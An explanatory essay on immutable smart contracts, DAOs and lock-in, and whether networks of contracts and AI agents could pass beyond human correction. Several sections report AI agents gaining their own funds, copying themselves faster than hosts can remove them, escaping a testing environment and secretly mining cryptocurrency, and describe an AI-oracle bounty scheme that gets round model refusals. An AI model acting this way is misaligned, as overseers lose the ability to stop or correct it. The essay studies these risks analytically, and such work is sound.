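# Autonomous organisations run by unchangeable smart contracts: irreversibility, lock-in and the power to amend or shut down

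## Immutable contracts, autonomous organisations and lock-in

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds assets and runs whenever someone calls it. An autonomous organisation uses smart contracts to carry out its rules and manage its treasury, whether or not human voters or AI agents also take part. Some smart contracts are immutable, which means nobody, including the programmer who wrote them, can change their code or rules after deployment. An organisation built on immutable contracts can go on collecting and paying out money after its founders have changed their minds, lost interest or died. People disagree about whether this is a danger, a protection or largely an illusion, and much of the disagreement depends on technical details.

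### How a contract runs

A blockchain is a ledger of accounts and transactions. Many computers, called nodes, each keep an identical copy. On Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for smart contracts, users send signed transactions to the network. Nodes called validators group these into blocks, and the other nodes rerun every transaction in a block before accepting it. If one operator tampered with a contract on their own machine, the results would differ from everyone else's and the other nodes would reject them. No company hosts the contract, so there is no administrator to ask for a change.

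Ethereum has two types of account. A person's account has a private key, a secret number with which the owner signs transactions. A contract's account has no key, and only its code controls it. *Ethereum accounts*, a page of Ethereum's developer documentation, lists four fields in every account: a counter, a balance, a fingerprint of its code and a fingerprint of its stored data. Only the code cannot be changed. Contracts are therefore immutable by default, and a programmer who wants to amend one later has to arrange for it before deployment. The usual method is an upgradeable contract, which looks up in its changeable data the address of a second contract that holds the working logic. By default nobody can delete a contract either, so deletion also has to be arranged before deployment. *Introduction to smart contracts*, from the same documentation, adds that interactions with a contract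 are irreversible.

That page illustrates the idea with a cupcake vending machine. The contract starts with 100 cupcakes, anyone can buy them at one ether each (ether is Ethereum's currency), and only the account that deployed the contract can refill the stock. The code is fixed, but it gives that account a special power. Programmers call a key with such powers an admin key. To learn who can do what to a contract, one has to check both whether its code can change and what powers the code grants.

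A contract cannot start itself. It has no key to sign with, so it runs only when somebody outside sends a transaction and pays the network's fee. Once running, it can move tokens, call other contracts and create new ones. But a contract written to pay salaries on the first of the month will do nothing that day unless someone calls it. Designers get round this by giving someone an incentive to make the call.

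A smart contract cannot look up outside information itself. If each node fetched a share price from a website while rerunning a transaction, two nodes might get different prices and disagree about the result, which would break the shared ledger. Outside facts have to come in through an oracle, a service that feeds data such as prices or weather readings to a contract. The contract cannot check whether the data are true. Buterin (2014), in *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More*, gave an extreme case in which the people who supply an organisation's data could collude so that its code treats sending its entire treasury to one address as the purchase of ten years of computing.

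People can choose to break a law and courts deal with them afterwards, whereas code mostly prevents the breach, as De Filippi and Hassan (2018) point out in *Blockchain Technology as a Regulatory Technology*. But rules in code are also more rigid. A court can adapt an ordinary contract when circumstances change, and Gandorfer and Micheler (2025) note in *Decentralized Organizations* that a smart contract does not necessarily allow this.

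### From vending machines to DAOs

The idea of smart contracts is older than blockchains. Szabo (1994), in *Smart Contracts*, defined a smart contract as a computerised protocol that executes the terms of a contract, and hoped such protocols would reduce cheating and the need for trusted intermediaries. In *The Idea of Smart Contracts* (1997), he called the vending machine their primitive ancestor.

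Vending machines automate sales, and Bitcoin brought automating a whole business closer because it let a program hold money without a bank account. Maxwell (2011), in *StorJ*, sketched a file-hosting program that charges its customers in bitcoin, pays for its own server and, when it has earned enough, rents another server and installs a copy of itself there. Because the program would not be able to find new hosting companies itself, an investor would supply a script for the new host along with the start-up money, and be repaid with interest once the copy had proved successful. Such a program, he wrote, would deal with people "as a peer, not as a tool".

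Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, developed this idea and tried to clarify its vocabulary. His decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, has its own capital, makes its own decisions and hires people for whatever it cannot do. He summed it up as "automation at the center, humans at the edges". In a plain decentralised organisation, by contrast, people make the decisions and code carries them out. He distinguished the two by whether collusion counts as a fault. A majority of members banding together to steer a decentralised organisation is the system working as intended, as in an election, whereas people banding together to steer a DAO means something has gone wrong.

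In 2013 two versions of Bitcoin's software disagreed about whether a block was valid, and the network split. The operators of the big mining pools (groups that combine their computing power to add blocks) met in an online chat and agreed to back one branch, which overtook the other after six hours. Buterin still thought Bitcoin was best classed as a DAO, with an imperfection in its autonomy.

The term "decentralised autonomous organisation" (DAO) now means an organisation that runs as smart contracts on top of an existing blockchain, and no longer the blockchain itself, according to Hassan and De Filippi's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, an entry in *Internet Policy Review*. In most DAOs today, people make the decisions. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement. Members hold governance tokens, which anyone can trade. Someone puts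 forward a proposal, perhaps to change a fee or spend part of the treasury, and the holders vote on it, most often yes or no with one vote per token. If the proposal passes, the change takes effect through the contracts.

How a DAO's vote takes effect depends on where it is held. In an on-chain vote, smart contracts encode the voting rules and record the ballots, which is secure and transparent, but voters pay fees. An off-chain vote takes place on an ordinary platform such as Snapshot, and only the final result goes on the blockchain. This is cheaper, but whoever holds the keys to the treasury still has to act on the result, and Balietti and colleagues warn that the DAO may fail to honour it.

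By Buterin's test, many of today's DAOs would be decentralised organisations but not autonomous ones. Gandorfer and Micheler reach a similar conclusion. They find that "autonomous" can mean either independence from the law and established institutions or automatic execution by code, and that DAOs have fully achieved neither.

AI agents are AI systems that take actions with tools, here often including a cryptocurrency wallet. They could bring back something like the original idea. Balietti and colleagues suggest that agents could watch for relevant proposals and vote on their owners' behalf, which would help with low turnout. They also describe Ailve DAO, an attempt to have one AI agent manage every proposal, vote and pay out funds, and worry that people would end up with little control. The agent's model runs outside the contract, on ordinary computers, because a single Ethereum contract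 can hold at most 24 kilobytes of code, far too little for a modern AI model. The agent sends transactions as any other account holder would.

### An organisation that rents out storage

Suppose a programmer deploys a set of contracts that rent out data storage. A customer encrypts a file, splits it into pieces and pays a deposit into the contracts' treasury. Suppliers around the world store the pieces. At regular intervals the contracts select a piece at random and pay a fixed sum to the first supplier who submits a mathematical proof of holding it. A small share of each deposit stays in the treasury as a reserve. The contracts have no voting mechanism and no admin key.

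The organisation acts only when someone sends it a transaction, which suppliers do in order to get paid. It needs no oracle as long as it charges and pays in the blockchain's own currency and the proofs need no outside facts. If its founder had set prices in dollars, someone would have to report the exchange rate to the contracts, and that person could distort every payment.

It is closer to Buterin's original picture than most actual DAOs are, and simpler than Maxwell's program, which had to manage its own servers. It is also brittle. If the currency loses 90% of its value, the fixed payments may no longer cover the suppliers' electricity, and nobody can raise them. If a customer stores stolen medical records, the contract will keep paying to store them. In both cases people might want a correction, meaning a human act that amends, pauses, reverses or ends the arrangement. Whether they can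 make one depends on exactly what is irreversible.

### Four things that may be irreversible

The storage organisation's code is irreversible in the plain sense that nobody can edit it. That alone does not bind anyone. A contract with an empty treasury and no customers is just as immutable, yet its founder can deploy a better version the next day and invite people to use that instead.

Making the code easy to change would not make completed transactions reversible. Suppose a bug causes the organisation to pay a supplier twice. The contracts have no function for taking money back, so the customers depend on the supplier's honesty or on a court that can find him. A DAO may vote to replace its faulty payment contract, but that does not recover the money already sent. An ordinary blockchain payment between two people, with no contract involved, is equally final.

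Control of the treasury can also become fixed while everything else can still be changed. Many organisations keep their funds in a multisig, a contract that releases money only when enough key-holders sign, for instance four out of seven. Such a group can lose three keys and carry on, but if it loses a fourth, nobody can move the funds again. Similarly, if one buyer acquires most of a DAO's tokens, that buyer can rewrite any upgradeable code, and the other members cannot vote the buyer out. Conversely, control can change while the code stays fixed, as in an immutable contract that lets members elect a new treasurer every year.

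People can also come to depend on an autonomous organisation. Customers may keep their only copies of important records with the storage organisation, and suppliers may have borrowed money to buy disks. Other programmers may have written contracts that call its contract, which they can do without asking because contracts are public. These people cannot easily leave, even if the founder kept an admin key and refunds every unhappy customer. Dependence does not require a blockchain, since a firm can be stuck with payroll software that its vendor rewrites every month. A customer who keeps a second copy elsewhere does not depend much on the storage organisation, even if its contract can never be changed.

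The first three hold only under the blockchain's own rules, which people can change. A hard fork changes those rules and can override what a contract did, if enough of the network's operators adopt it. Ethereum's community made one in 2016 to return money that a hacker had taken from The DAO, an early investment fund. About 15% of the participants in the decision refused, according to *Collective intelligence and the blockchain* (Baronchelli, 2021), and they kept the unaltered chain running as Ethereum Classic. A hard fork can therefore undo a payment or restore control of a treasury, but it doesn't help a customer who has nowhere else to store files.

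### What lock-in means

Dependence on an immutable contract is related to an older idea in economics, lock-in. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David used the QWERTY keyboard to show how a standard can outlast the reasons for its adoption. Typists learned the layout that offices used, and offices bought machines with the layout that typists knew, so every year of training and purchasing made a change more expensive.

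W. Brian Arthur gave the mechanism a mathematical form in 1989. In simplified terms, people arrive one after another in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Some have a natural preference for A and others for B, but each technology also becomes more useful with every person who has already adopted it. Someone who prefers A gets $a + r n_A$ from choosing it and $b + r n_B$ from choosing B, where $a > b$, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of earlier adopters, and $r$ is the benefit from each of them. That person will choose B all the same once

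$$n_B - n_A > \frac{a-b}{r}.$$

If the preference for A is worth 10 and each earlier adopter adds 0.1, then once B leads by 101 adopters, both groups choose B and its lead can only grow. Arthur showed that in this model one technology is certain to take the whole market eventually. Which one wins depends on accidents in the early order of arrival, and it may be the one that would have served people worse in the long run. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that the evidence against QWERTY was poor. That weakens David's example more than Arthur's model, which requires only increasing returns and a cost to being in the minority.

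The storage organisation could have such returns. More suppliers make it more reliable, which attracts customers, whose deposits attract more suppliers. A rival with better rules might then fail to win anyone over, because each customer would lose by moving first. This could happen without immutable code, but immutability removes the remedy usually open to an incumbent's users, which is to press it to improve its terms, so they can only leave.

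Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, use "lock-in" for something more extreme. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill wrote of value lock-in, in which one value system, or a fixed set of them, prevails for an extremely long time. Lock-in as economists use the term may last a few decades and end when something much better comes along, whereas longtermists worry about arrangements that might never end. Both uses fit a common definition: a state that persists because leaving or changing it has become impossible or too costly, even if most people would prefer another. A storage service that loses its customers to a cheaper competitor is not locked in under either use, even if its code is permanent.

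Some writers fear that immutable organisations which hold money, employ people and AI agents, and come to rely on one another could grow into a network that no human decision can correct. Defenders of immutability value it because it stops insiders and governments from changing the rules to harm the people who rely on them. Others doubt that the networks are so hard to stop, since they need operators, hosting, exchanges and customers, all of which outsiders can reach. A more practical group would write limited powers to amend and shut down into the contracts from the start, for example with a compulsory delay before any change (a timelock) or a function that halts the contract (a kill switch).

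## The view that such networks could pass beyond human correction

Most writers who worry about autonomous organisations have addressed one part of the problem. Legal scholars have written about code that its author cannot withdraw, computer scientists about AI agents that nobody can switch off, and AI safety researchers about economies that stop needing people. No single text joins these parts into one argument, though the *Whitepaper Postscript* of MolochDAO, which hands out funding, makes a very short attempt. It describes a progression from smart contracts to an automated global financial system, and then to an artificial general intelligence that turns the world into a paperclip machine. It calls this a real existential risk but does not explain how one stage would lead to the next.

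A fuller version of the argument combines several sources. It starts with organisations whose rules nobody can change and whose contracts refer to one another so rigidly that nobody can replace one without replacing the others. Their treasuries pay people and machines to keep the network going, and each new user makes it harder for the rest to leave. AI agents then take over the jobs of the people who might have objected, until nobody is both able and inclined to correct anything.

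### Contracts that nobody can repair one at a time

De Filippi and Hassan conclude that because a DAO has no central server, nobody can shut it down unless its designers built in a kill switch. Token holders can still correct it, however, if they can vote to replace the code.

Whether a programmer can replace one faulty contract and leave the others alone depends on how the contracts find each other. Suppose the organisation that rents out storage consists of a vault, which holds the customers' deposits, and a checker, which tests the suppliers' proofs. The programmer hard-coded the checker's address, writing it into the vault's code as a constant. If someone discovers how to forge proofs, anyone can deploy a corrected checker, but it will have a new address and the vault will keep using the old one. To repair the checker, people have to replace the vault as well and persuade the customers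 to move their deposits, which is possible only if the vault lets them withdraw.

Other contracts may depend on the vault in turn. An insurance contract that compensates customers for lost files may contain the vault's address, and a lending contract may accept suppliers' future earnings from the vault as security. Replacing one contract then means replacing every contract that reaches it through a chain of fixed addresses. The chain can also form a loop. Ethereum normally derives a contract's address from the account that deploys it and that account's transaction counter, so a programmer can calculate two addresses in advance and write each into the other's code. Nobody can then replace either contract alone. If the contracts belong to different organisations, their users have to agree to move together, and nobody has the authority to make them.

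This follows from how Ethereum works, though De Filippi and Hassan do not discuss it and it plays no part in the arguments about AI agents. Programmers can avoid this by making the vault upgradeable, but then somebody has to hold the power to change its rules.

### Paying people to keep it going

A network of contracts keeps running only as long as someone has a reason to call them. De Filippi and Hassan call a DAO self-sufficient in the sense that it can charge users for its services and use the income to hire people or other contracts. Whether the income would cover the costs is an empirical question, but if it does, the organisation does not depend on anyone's loyalty.

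Suppose the storage organisation's 1,000 suppliers learn that it holds stolen medical records, and 900 resign. The contracts still pay a fixed sum to the first supplier who proves possession of a piece, so if the remaining 100 have copies of the same files, each now wins about ten times as often. In a company, a mass resignation puts pressure on a manager who can change the policy. This organisation has no manager, and each resignation raises the expected earnings of the suppliers who stay.

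Contracts can also pay for things that happen away from the blockchain, but this is harder because the code needs a way to verify them. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain how AI could solve this problem for criminals. In their example, a contract offers a bounty for vandalising the Washington Monument. The vandal first sends the contract a note reading "Red Balloon", sealed so that nobody can read or alter it. He then flies a giant red balloon from the monument, waits for the news reports and unseals the note. The contract uses an oracle to query a language model on whether reports of the vandalism mention a red balloon. If they do, it pays the vandal, who never has to meet anyone or give his name.

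Allen and colleagues point out that the scheme is vulnerable because the people who run the oracle can have their model refuse such requests. This safeguard fails if the question looks innocent out of context, or if somebody sets up an oracle service without safety checks.

### The cost of leaving, in numbers

Customers who dislike how such a network operates could leave, but they have less to gain from choosing a rival than the newcomers in Arthur's model of competing technologies, who were making their first choice.

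Suppose 1,000 people use the network and each gains 0.01 from every fellow user, about 10 in all. A better rival appears. It gives each user an extra 3, and joining costs 1 in time and trouble. If everyone moves, each person ends up with $10 + 3 - 1 = 12$. But someone who moves alone finds no fellow users at the other end and gets only $3 - 1 = 2$. Once $m$ people have moved, staying is worth $0.01(1000 - m)$ and moving is worth $0.01m + 2$, so moving pays only when

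$$0.01m + 2 > 0.01(1000 - m), \quad\text{which means}\quad m > 400.$$

All 1,000 users may want the rival to win, and each may still be right to stay put. Larger networks are harder to leave, even if the rival's advantages stay the same:

| Users | Worth of staying if everyone stays | Worth of moving alone | People who must move before it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 400 |
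| 10,000 | 100 | 2 | 4,900 |

With 200 users the network would empty by itself. With 10,000, almost half of them would have to go first.

Locked-in users could still leave. The rival could pay them to switch, offering almost 8 to the first person and slightly less to each one after that, or about 1,600 in total by the time 400 had moved. The users would gain 2,000 between them, so a rival that could recover the money later might find this worthwhile. Users could also sign up to a contract that moves all of them at once when enough have signed, a task that suits smart contracts well. An immutable network, meanwhile, cannot cut its prices or copy the rival's improvements to keep its customers.

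Hard-coded addresses make moving even less worthwhile. A customer may have an insurance policy and a loan that work only with the old vault, and would have to replace both to move. If that raises the cost of joining the rival from 1 to 3, a move by everyone leaves each person with 10, the same as before. Even a perfectly organised exit would then gain them nothing, although they would all have chosen the rival if they had been starting afresh.

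### Agents with money that nobody can freeze

The points so far would hold even if people did all the work. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025, updated 2026), a position paper, argues that four properties of blockchains become more dangerous when AI agents can use these tools.

Sovereignty, in this argument, means that no institution can stop a transaction. Banks can freeze an account or halt a payment when a government tells them to, and blockchains were designed to avoid such control. Payments, like code, cannot be changed once recorded. Balances belong to pseudonymous addresses rather than named people, so investigators may struggle to tell who is behind a transaction, or whether it is a person at all. Smart contracts pay a seller automatically once the conditions are met, so strangers and criminals can do business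 without trusting each other.

Marino and Juels derive three kinds of harm from these properties, which they call Autonomy, Anonymity and Automaticity. Autonomy, which bears most directly on correction, covers cases in which an agent uses a blockchain for harmful ends and people find it very difficult to stop the agent or undo the damage. The harm may happen on the blockchain itself, as with fraud, or outside it, as when an agent pays a bribe. It may also come later, as when an agent at first only trades tokens and then spends its profits on computing power for cyberattacks.

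Marino and Juels's running example begins with a person who tells an agent to increase their cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent deploys a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme, in which money from new members pays the earlier ones. Nobody can remove the contract, so the agent can keep collecting the proceeds and spending them on something else while it is active. If somebody manages to shut down the agent, the contract may still attract victims, because it doesn't depend on the agent to run. Marino and Juels describe a long tail of harm that extends far into the future.

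Marino and Juels also describe real mishaps. Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency. Another agent, Lobstar Wilde, meant to tip someone about $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker tricked a third, AIxbt, into handing over $100,000. The Alibaba case is the most relevant because nobody had told the agent to look for money. But Marino and Juels do not report that anyone tried to stop these agents and failed.

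They answer the objection that these are old blockchain crimes now committed by agents by saying that agents can operate in large numbers, make mistakes, and pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave them. They also concede that the four properties do not always hold. Exchanges can identify customers, the issuers of some tokens can freeze them, and Ethereum has rolled back a theft at least once. These exceptions would reduce the harms, and the proposed defences rely on them.

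The pyramid scheme is a clear case of irreversible code and irreversible payments, but a poor example of lock-in. Nobody relies on it for anything they need, and it would end if people stopped joining. An arrangement would pass beyond correction in the stronger sense only if people wanted it stopped but could not manage without it.

### Agents that pay their own way

Marino and Juels think that access to cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous capability, the term AI developers use for an ability that could enable great harm, because an agent with cryptocurrency can buy things, including the computing power to run copies of itself. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible result, the self-sovereign agent, which it defines as a persistent AI system that can obtain and allocate the resources to sustain itself, and can plan, decide and act through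 digital interfaces without ongoing human involvement. Such an agent earns and spends its own money, can move or copy itself between computers so that no single party can easily shut it down, and changes its methods when circumstances change.

They describe four levels on the way there. At Level 1, an agent can use tools and carry out long tasks, but a human sponsor supplies its accounts and computing power, and anyone can shut it down by ending its process. A Level 2 agent holds its own funds and earns enough to cover its costs, but it still runs on one host, which can switch it off however much money it has. A Level 3 agent rents new servers and copies its code, keys and memory to them, so that if one copy is lost, the others survive. A Level 4 agent also rewrites its strategies, tools and code, tests the changes and withdraws the ones that fail.

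The threshold for Level 2 is that expected revenue $R$ over some period at least covers operating costs:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}.$$

The terms on the right are the cost of running the AI model, of outside tools, of servers and storage, of transaction fees, and of failed attempts. The threshold for Level 3 is that copies appear faster than people take them down:

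$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}.$$

Money connects the two conditions. Suppose an agent earns $30 a day and spends $28. If setting up a copy costs $50, its $2 daily profit pays for one every 25 days. If the copies do equally well, the family grows only if each one survives for more than 25 days on average. A family of agents that barely breaks even is therefore easy to suppress, because hosts have about 25 days to find and shut down each copy.

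Even a family that meets the condition can die out by chance. In the standard mathematical model, copies appear and disappear independently. If three appear for every two that people remove, a family that begins with one copy still has a two-in-three chance of dying out, compared with less than 2% for a family that begins with ten. Real removals would often not be independent, which is worse for the agent. If every copy uses the same AI provider, one ban could remove them all in an afternoon.

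Human control also depends on who owns the money. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. The copies may share one wallet with the developer, who can then stop them all by withdrawing the funds. Each copy may have its own wallet, which leaves the developer no control over it. Or each may keep its own wallet and pay the developer part of its surplus, like a tax. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to come first.

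Qu and colleagues argue that developers may have a financial reason to give up control of an agent. They say that platforms often put a developer's profits at risk because they can suspend accounts or change their terms, so an agent that depends on no single platform may earn more over time. Some people might release one purely as an experiment. Qu and colleagues accept that agents still struggle to earn a steady income, which helps to explain why no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet.

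Qu and colleagues' definition does not require a smart contract. The agent needs a way to hold money that nobody can confiscate, and an ordinary cryptocurrency wallet, which is just a key, is enough. The agent does resemble an immutable contract in one way, because Qu and colleagues assume, for the sake of analysis, that it keeps the high-level goal its developer gave it, such as survival or steady revenue, and adapts only the means. A developer who came to regret the goal would be unable to change it, just as the founder of an immutable organisation cannot change its rules.

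Such agents might also employ people. The platform RentaHuman already lets agents hire humans for physical tasks, and Qu and colleagues worry that agents could become "capital owners" and use human labour to sustain and expand themselves.

Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down, which may have wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Somebody might release one deliberately, or an agent built for ordinary customers might escape its closed environment and copy itself. The operator of a conventional platform can suspend a misbehaving agent or reverse a fraudulent payment, but nobody has that role on a blockchain. If no person directs the agent's transactions, it is also unclear who would be held legally responsible. Allen and colleagues list how to detect and shut down such an agent as an open research question.

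People who hold this view do not claim that such a network exists. In some experiments they cite, AI models created a live, separate copy of themselves on the same machine. In others, models did many of the tasks needed to copy themselves to outside computers, such as renting servers and writing self-spreading programs, but did not complete the whole process. Identity checks were a particular obstacle. The second group of experiments dates from 2025, so it is weak evidence about what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

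In September 2026 the AI policy writer Dean Ball discussed the idea in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He began with an incident earlier that year in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal testing environment and into the networks of Hugging Face, another AI company. The agents' weights, the numbers that make up an AI model, stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout, so someone could still have cut the power. Ball therefore calls those agents rogue but not sovereign.

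Ball expects some AI agents to work in swarms that resemble "autonomous digital corporations", with a hierarchy, a bureaucracy and even an institutional culture, but running at machine speed. A swarm could combine models from rival developers and spread across dozens of cloud companies, so it could not be shut down from any one place. Ball reports having met people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release such swarms, either as a kind of performance art or because they believe that mere computation cannot be unsafe.

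Ball thinks self-sovereign AI is inevitable, but he is much less sure how much of it there will be. The only technical limit he finds is that large models are expensive to run, so every agent has to find money for computing. He suspects that competition would push the price of online gig work down to subsistence level, and that many agents would turn to crime. In some futures, operating independently is barely profitable and few agents do it. This uncertainty matters because a handful of struggling agents would be a nuisance, but whole industries would not rely on them.

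### Economies that stop needing people

A network could also escape human correction even if no agent broke out and every contract could be changed. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person or machine is the cause. In the best known, companies adopt AI software that makes better management decisions than their managers do. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind, so nearly all companies automate. The automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that can run without input from any company outside it.

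In the story, the automated companies make deals so fast that banks become a bottleneck, and the companies switch to purely digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Meanwhile, people receive an abundance of cheap goods, so it is hard to show in court that the companies harm anyone. By the time people see that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can no longer stop them.

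Critch explains this as a "robust agent-agnostic process", one that continues whichever agents carry out its parts. His main example is competitive pressure to produce. If one company withdraws on moral grounds, another takes its customers, much as the remaining storage suppliers profit when others resign. *TASRA*, Critch and Russell's (2023) taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, uses the production web to illustrate how whole industries could get out of control in a closed loop.

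A reader of Critch's original post reasonably objected that a company whose AI really served its shareholders could also automate fully, join the trading network and produce just as efficiently. The reader asked when such a company would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. If every company in the network had faithful AI and human owners, competition alone would not obviously lead to disaster. The objection is weaker for an autonomous organisation without shareholders. If no one can vote, withdraw profits or amend the rules, the AI has no owner to be faithful to. Most DAOs do have token holders, who could act as owners if they were attentive.

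Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this worry to the economy, culture and the state. They argue that these systems serve human interests fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because the systems need people to function. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them content.

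If AI did most of the work, people would no longer be needed for it and would lose much of their power to steer society. Strikes would achieve little, and people without wages would have less money to spend. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. The loss of influence would also spread from the economy to politics and culture, since companies could spend their growing wealth on changing laws and opinions that stood in their way. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could become effectively irreversible, even without a sudden leap in AI ability or a conspiracy among machines.

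They also describe a pressure on individuals to use AI, similar to the one in the switching example. As AI systems carry more of a society's conversation and entertainment, people who avoid them lose touch with everyone else. In time, some parts of culture might be accessible only through AI, much as people already need lawyers to deal with the courts.

One weakness of the argument is that it relies heavily on people being needed. Pensioners no longer work, yet they vote, own shares and receive a good deal of attention from governments. People can evidently keep deliberate control for some time after their labour stops mattering. But most other adults in pensioners' societies still work, so their example does not show what would happen if hardly anyone did.

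On this argument, an autonomous organisation's loss of human staff might matter even if nobody touches the code. A human supplier can refuse to store stolen records, leak the story to a newspaper or persuade colleagues to join a rival. An agent told to maximise its earnings will probably do none of these things. Its developer could train it to refuse illegal work, and Qu and colleagues think such training would help, though they do not expect it to hold against every financial temptation. Only the customers would then be left to object, and their ability to leave depends on the sums above.

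### What immutable contracts add

The arguments differ in how much they depend on immutable contracts. De Filippi and Hassan's claim about shutdown, the problem of fixed addresses and the pyramid scheme that outlives its author all depend on them. The switching example applies to any organisation whose users benefit from one another's presence, including a social network run by an ordinary company. Self-sovereign agents and Ball's swarms need only money that others cannot seize. Critch's companies could have boards of directors and amendable statutes, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss AI and institutions in general, not blockchains.

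Immutable contracts are still useful to the networks in these arguments, because contracts and agents have opposite weaknesses. Contracts cannot adapt, as the storage organisation's fixed payments showed, but an agent could notice a fall in the currency, raise money and deploy a second contract that topped up the payments. Agents are easy to interfere with, since their hosts can switch them off and whoever controls their instructions can change them. A contract provides rules that survive the loss of any particular agent, and a treasury that pays whichever agent does the work.

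Suppose self-sovereign agents supply all the storage for an autonomous organisation with 10,000 customers, including several hospitals. People discover that the organisation also stores stolen records and decide to shut it down. They cannot edit the contracts. If they remove some of the agents, the rest earn more and can afford to copy themselves sooner. If they ask the customers to leave, each will want nearly half of the others to leave first. They could still seek a hard fork, but blockchain operators who have no objection to the organisation would have to agree.

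The strongest form of this case depends on four conditions. The agents must earn enough to cover their costs, hosts must be slow to remove them, customers must have no second copy of their files, and the designers must have left out any means of changing the contracts. Even if each condition had a 70% chance of holding, and they were independent, the chance of all four holding would be only about 24%. They may not be independent, since a profitable network could more easily copy its agents and attract customers, and that would make the combination more likely than that figure.

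## The view that rules nobody can change protect people

People who defend immutable contracts worry that a power to correct is also a power to seize, to censor and to favour friends. Anyone able to shut down the storage organisation because it holds stolen medical records could also shut it down because it holds a newspaper's leaked documents, perhaps because a minister ordered it or a criminal threatened their family. Defenders think the surest way to prevent such abuse is for nobody to have the power.

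Defenders of immutability want services that no owner can take away. Blockchain Commons lists some mild, familiar losses, such as contacts on Google's social network when it shut down, internet radios that stopped working, and music files that vanished. In its account, a useful service becomes essential, a company starts collecting rent on it, and the company closes it when the profits dry up.

### Trust, neutrality and fewer votes

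Szabo's *Money, Blockchains, and Social Scalability* defines trust minimisation as reducing people's vulnerability to harmful behaviour by one another, outsiders and intermediaries. The administrator of an ordinary web server can read, alter or delete anything on it, so customers rely on that person's honesty and on courts and police, whose reach often ends at the national border. Public blockchains instead rely on a great deal of duplicated computing, which Szabo thinks is a good trade because computers are cheaper than lawyers, accountants and police. His earlier essay, *Trusted Third Parties are Security Holes*, argued that reliance on trusted parties causes most of the costs and risks in a security protocol.

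Szabo says that no technology is fully trustless, and he accepts that courts will sometimes want to reverse a payment. Bitcoin's developers hold that a legal decision never justifies a hard fork, so in his view a court should order the recipient to send the money back, or confiscate the recipient's keys. Those remedies work against a person, but no key controls the storage organisation's treasury, so a judge who wanted it to return a deposit would have nobody to order.

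Buterin (2020), in *Credible Neutrality As A Guiding Principle*, is more concerned with fairness. A mechanism is credibly neutral if people can easily see from its design that it does not discriminate for or against anyone in particular. Paying two ether to whoever adds a block meets this standard, but paying Bob 1,000 coins because he has written a lot of code does not, even if he deserves the money. Buterin's four rules for designers are to write no particular people or outcomes into the mechanism, to let everyone inspect the code and verify that it runs correctly, to keep the mechanism simple, and not to change it too often.

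Buterin justifies the last rule, against frequent change, with a "veil of ignorance". When the storage organisation's founder sets the payments, she cannot know who will be supplying disks in ten years, so she can hardly favour them. If she can revise the payments in year five, and her brother owns a warehouse full of disks in Iceland by then, she can add a bonus for cold climates. Each revision gives the person making it another chance to reward friends and punish enemies. Buterin does not say, though, that a mechanism should never change.

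*Governance Minimization* (2020), by the investment firm Paradigm, turns similar ideas into business advice. It recommends removing every decision that a protocol can do without, because developers will build on something only if they trust it not to change against their interests. Facebook and Twitter invited outside developers to build on their platforms and later restricted them, which killed many applications. Paradigm doubts that votes by token holders would do better. Many users and developers own no tokens, some holders want a quick profit or own more of another project's tokens, and attackers have voted with borrowed tokens.

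Paradigm's model is HTTP and SMTP, the protocols behind the web and email, which everyone can rely on because no company controls them. Both can still be changed. Engineers have revised HTTP several times, most recently with HTTP/3 in 2022, and website owners have switched when it suited them. The example supports letting users decide when to upgrade, which Paradigm also favours, but gives little support for code that nobody can ever alter.

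The Ethereum Foundation (2026) takes a harder line in a mandate written for "a thousand-year horizon". It wants all its work to function without kill switches. It also wants Ethereum to pass a "walkaway test", meaning that it would keep working if the Foundation and today's developers disappeared. The mandate lists legal restrictions among the pressures that the technology should resist. Under that standard, a court acting for fraud victims counts as outside pressure just as a dictator does. A defender can reply that a dictator could use any opening left for the court. Whether it is better to shut out both depends on which of them people are more likely to face.

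### Contracts launched without keys

Some programmers have acted on these ideas. Liquity is a lending service on Ethereum where borrowers deposit ether and receive a stablecoin, a token meant to keep the value of one dollar. Its designers state that it has no admin key and that nobody can alter its rules. They fixed some of its numbers in advance and left formulas to adjust the others. Borrowing fees, for example, depend on a rate that the contracts calculate from recent redemptions of the stablecoin. The designer of another stablecoin, USM, explains in *13 dev takeaways from developing the USM stablecoin* that he made its contracts immutable because the crudest way to prevent abuse of power is to "throw away the keys". He admits that this also removes the ability to fix bugs.

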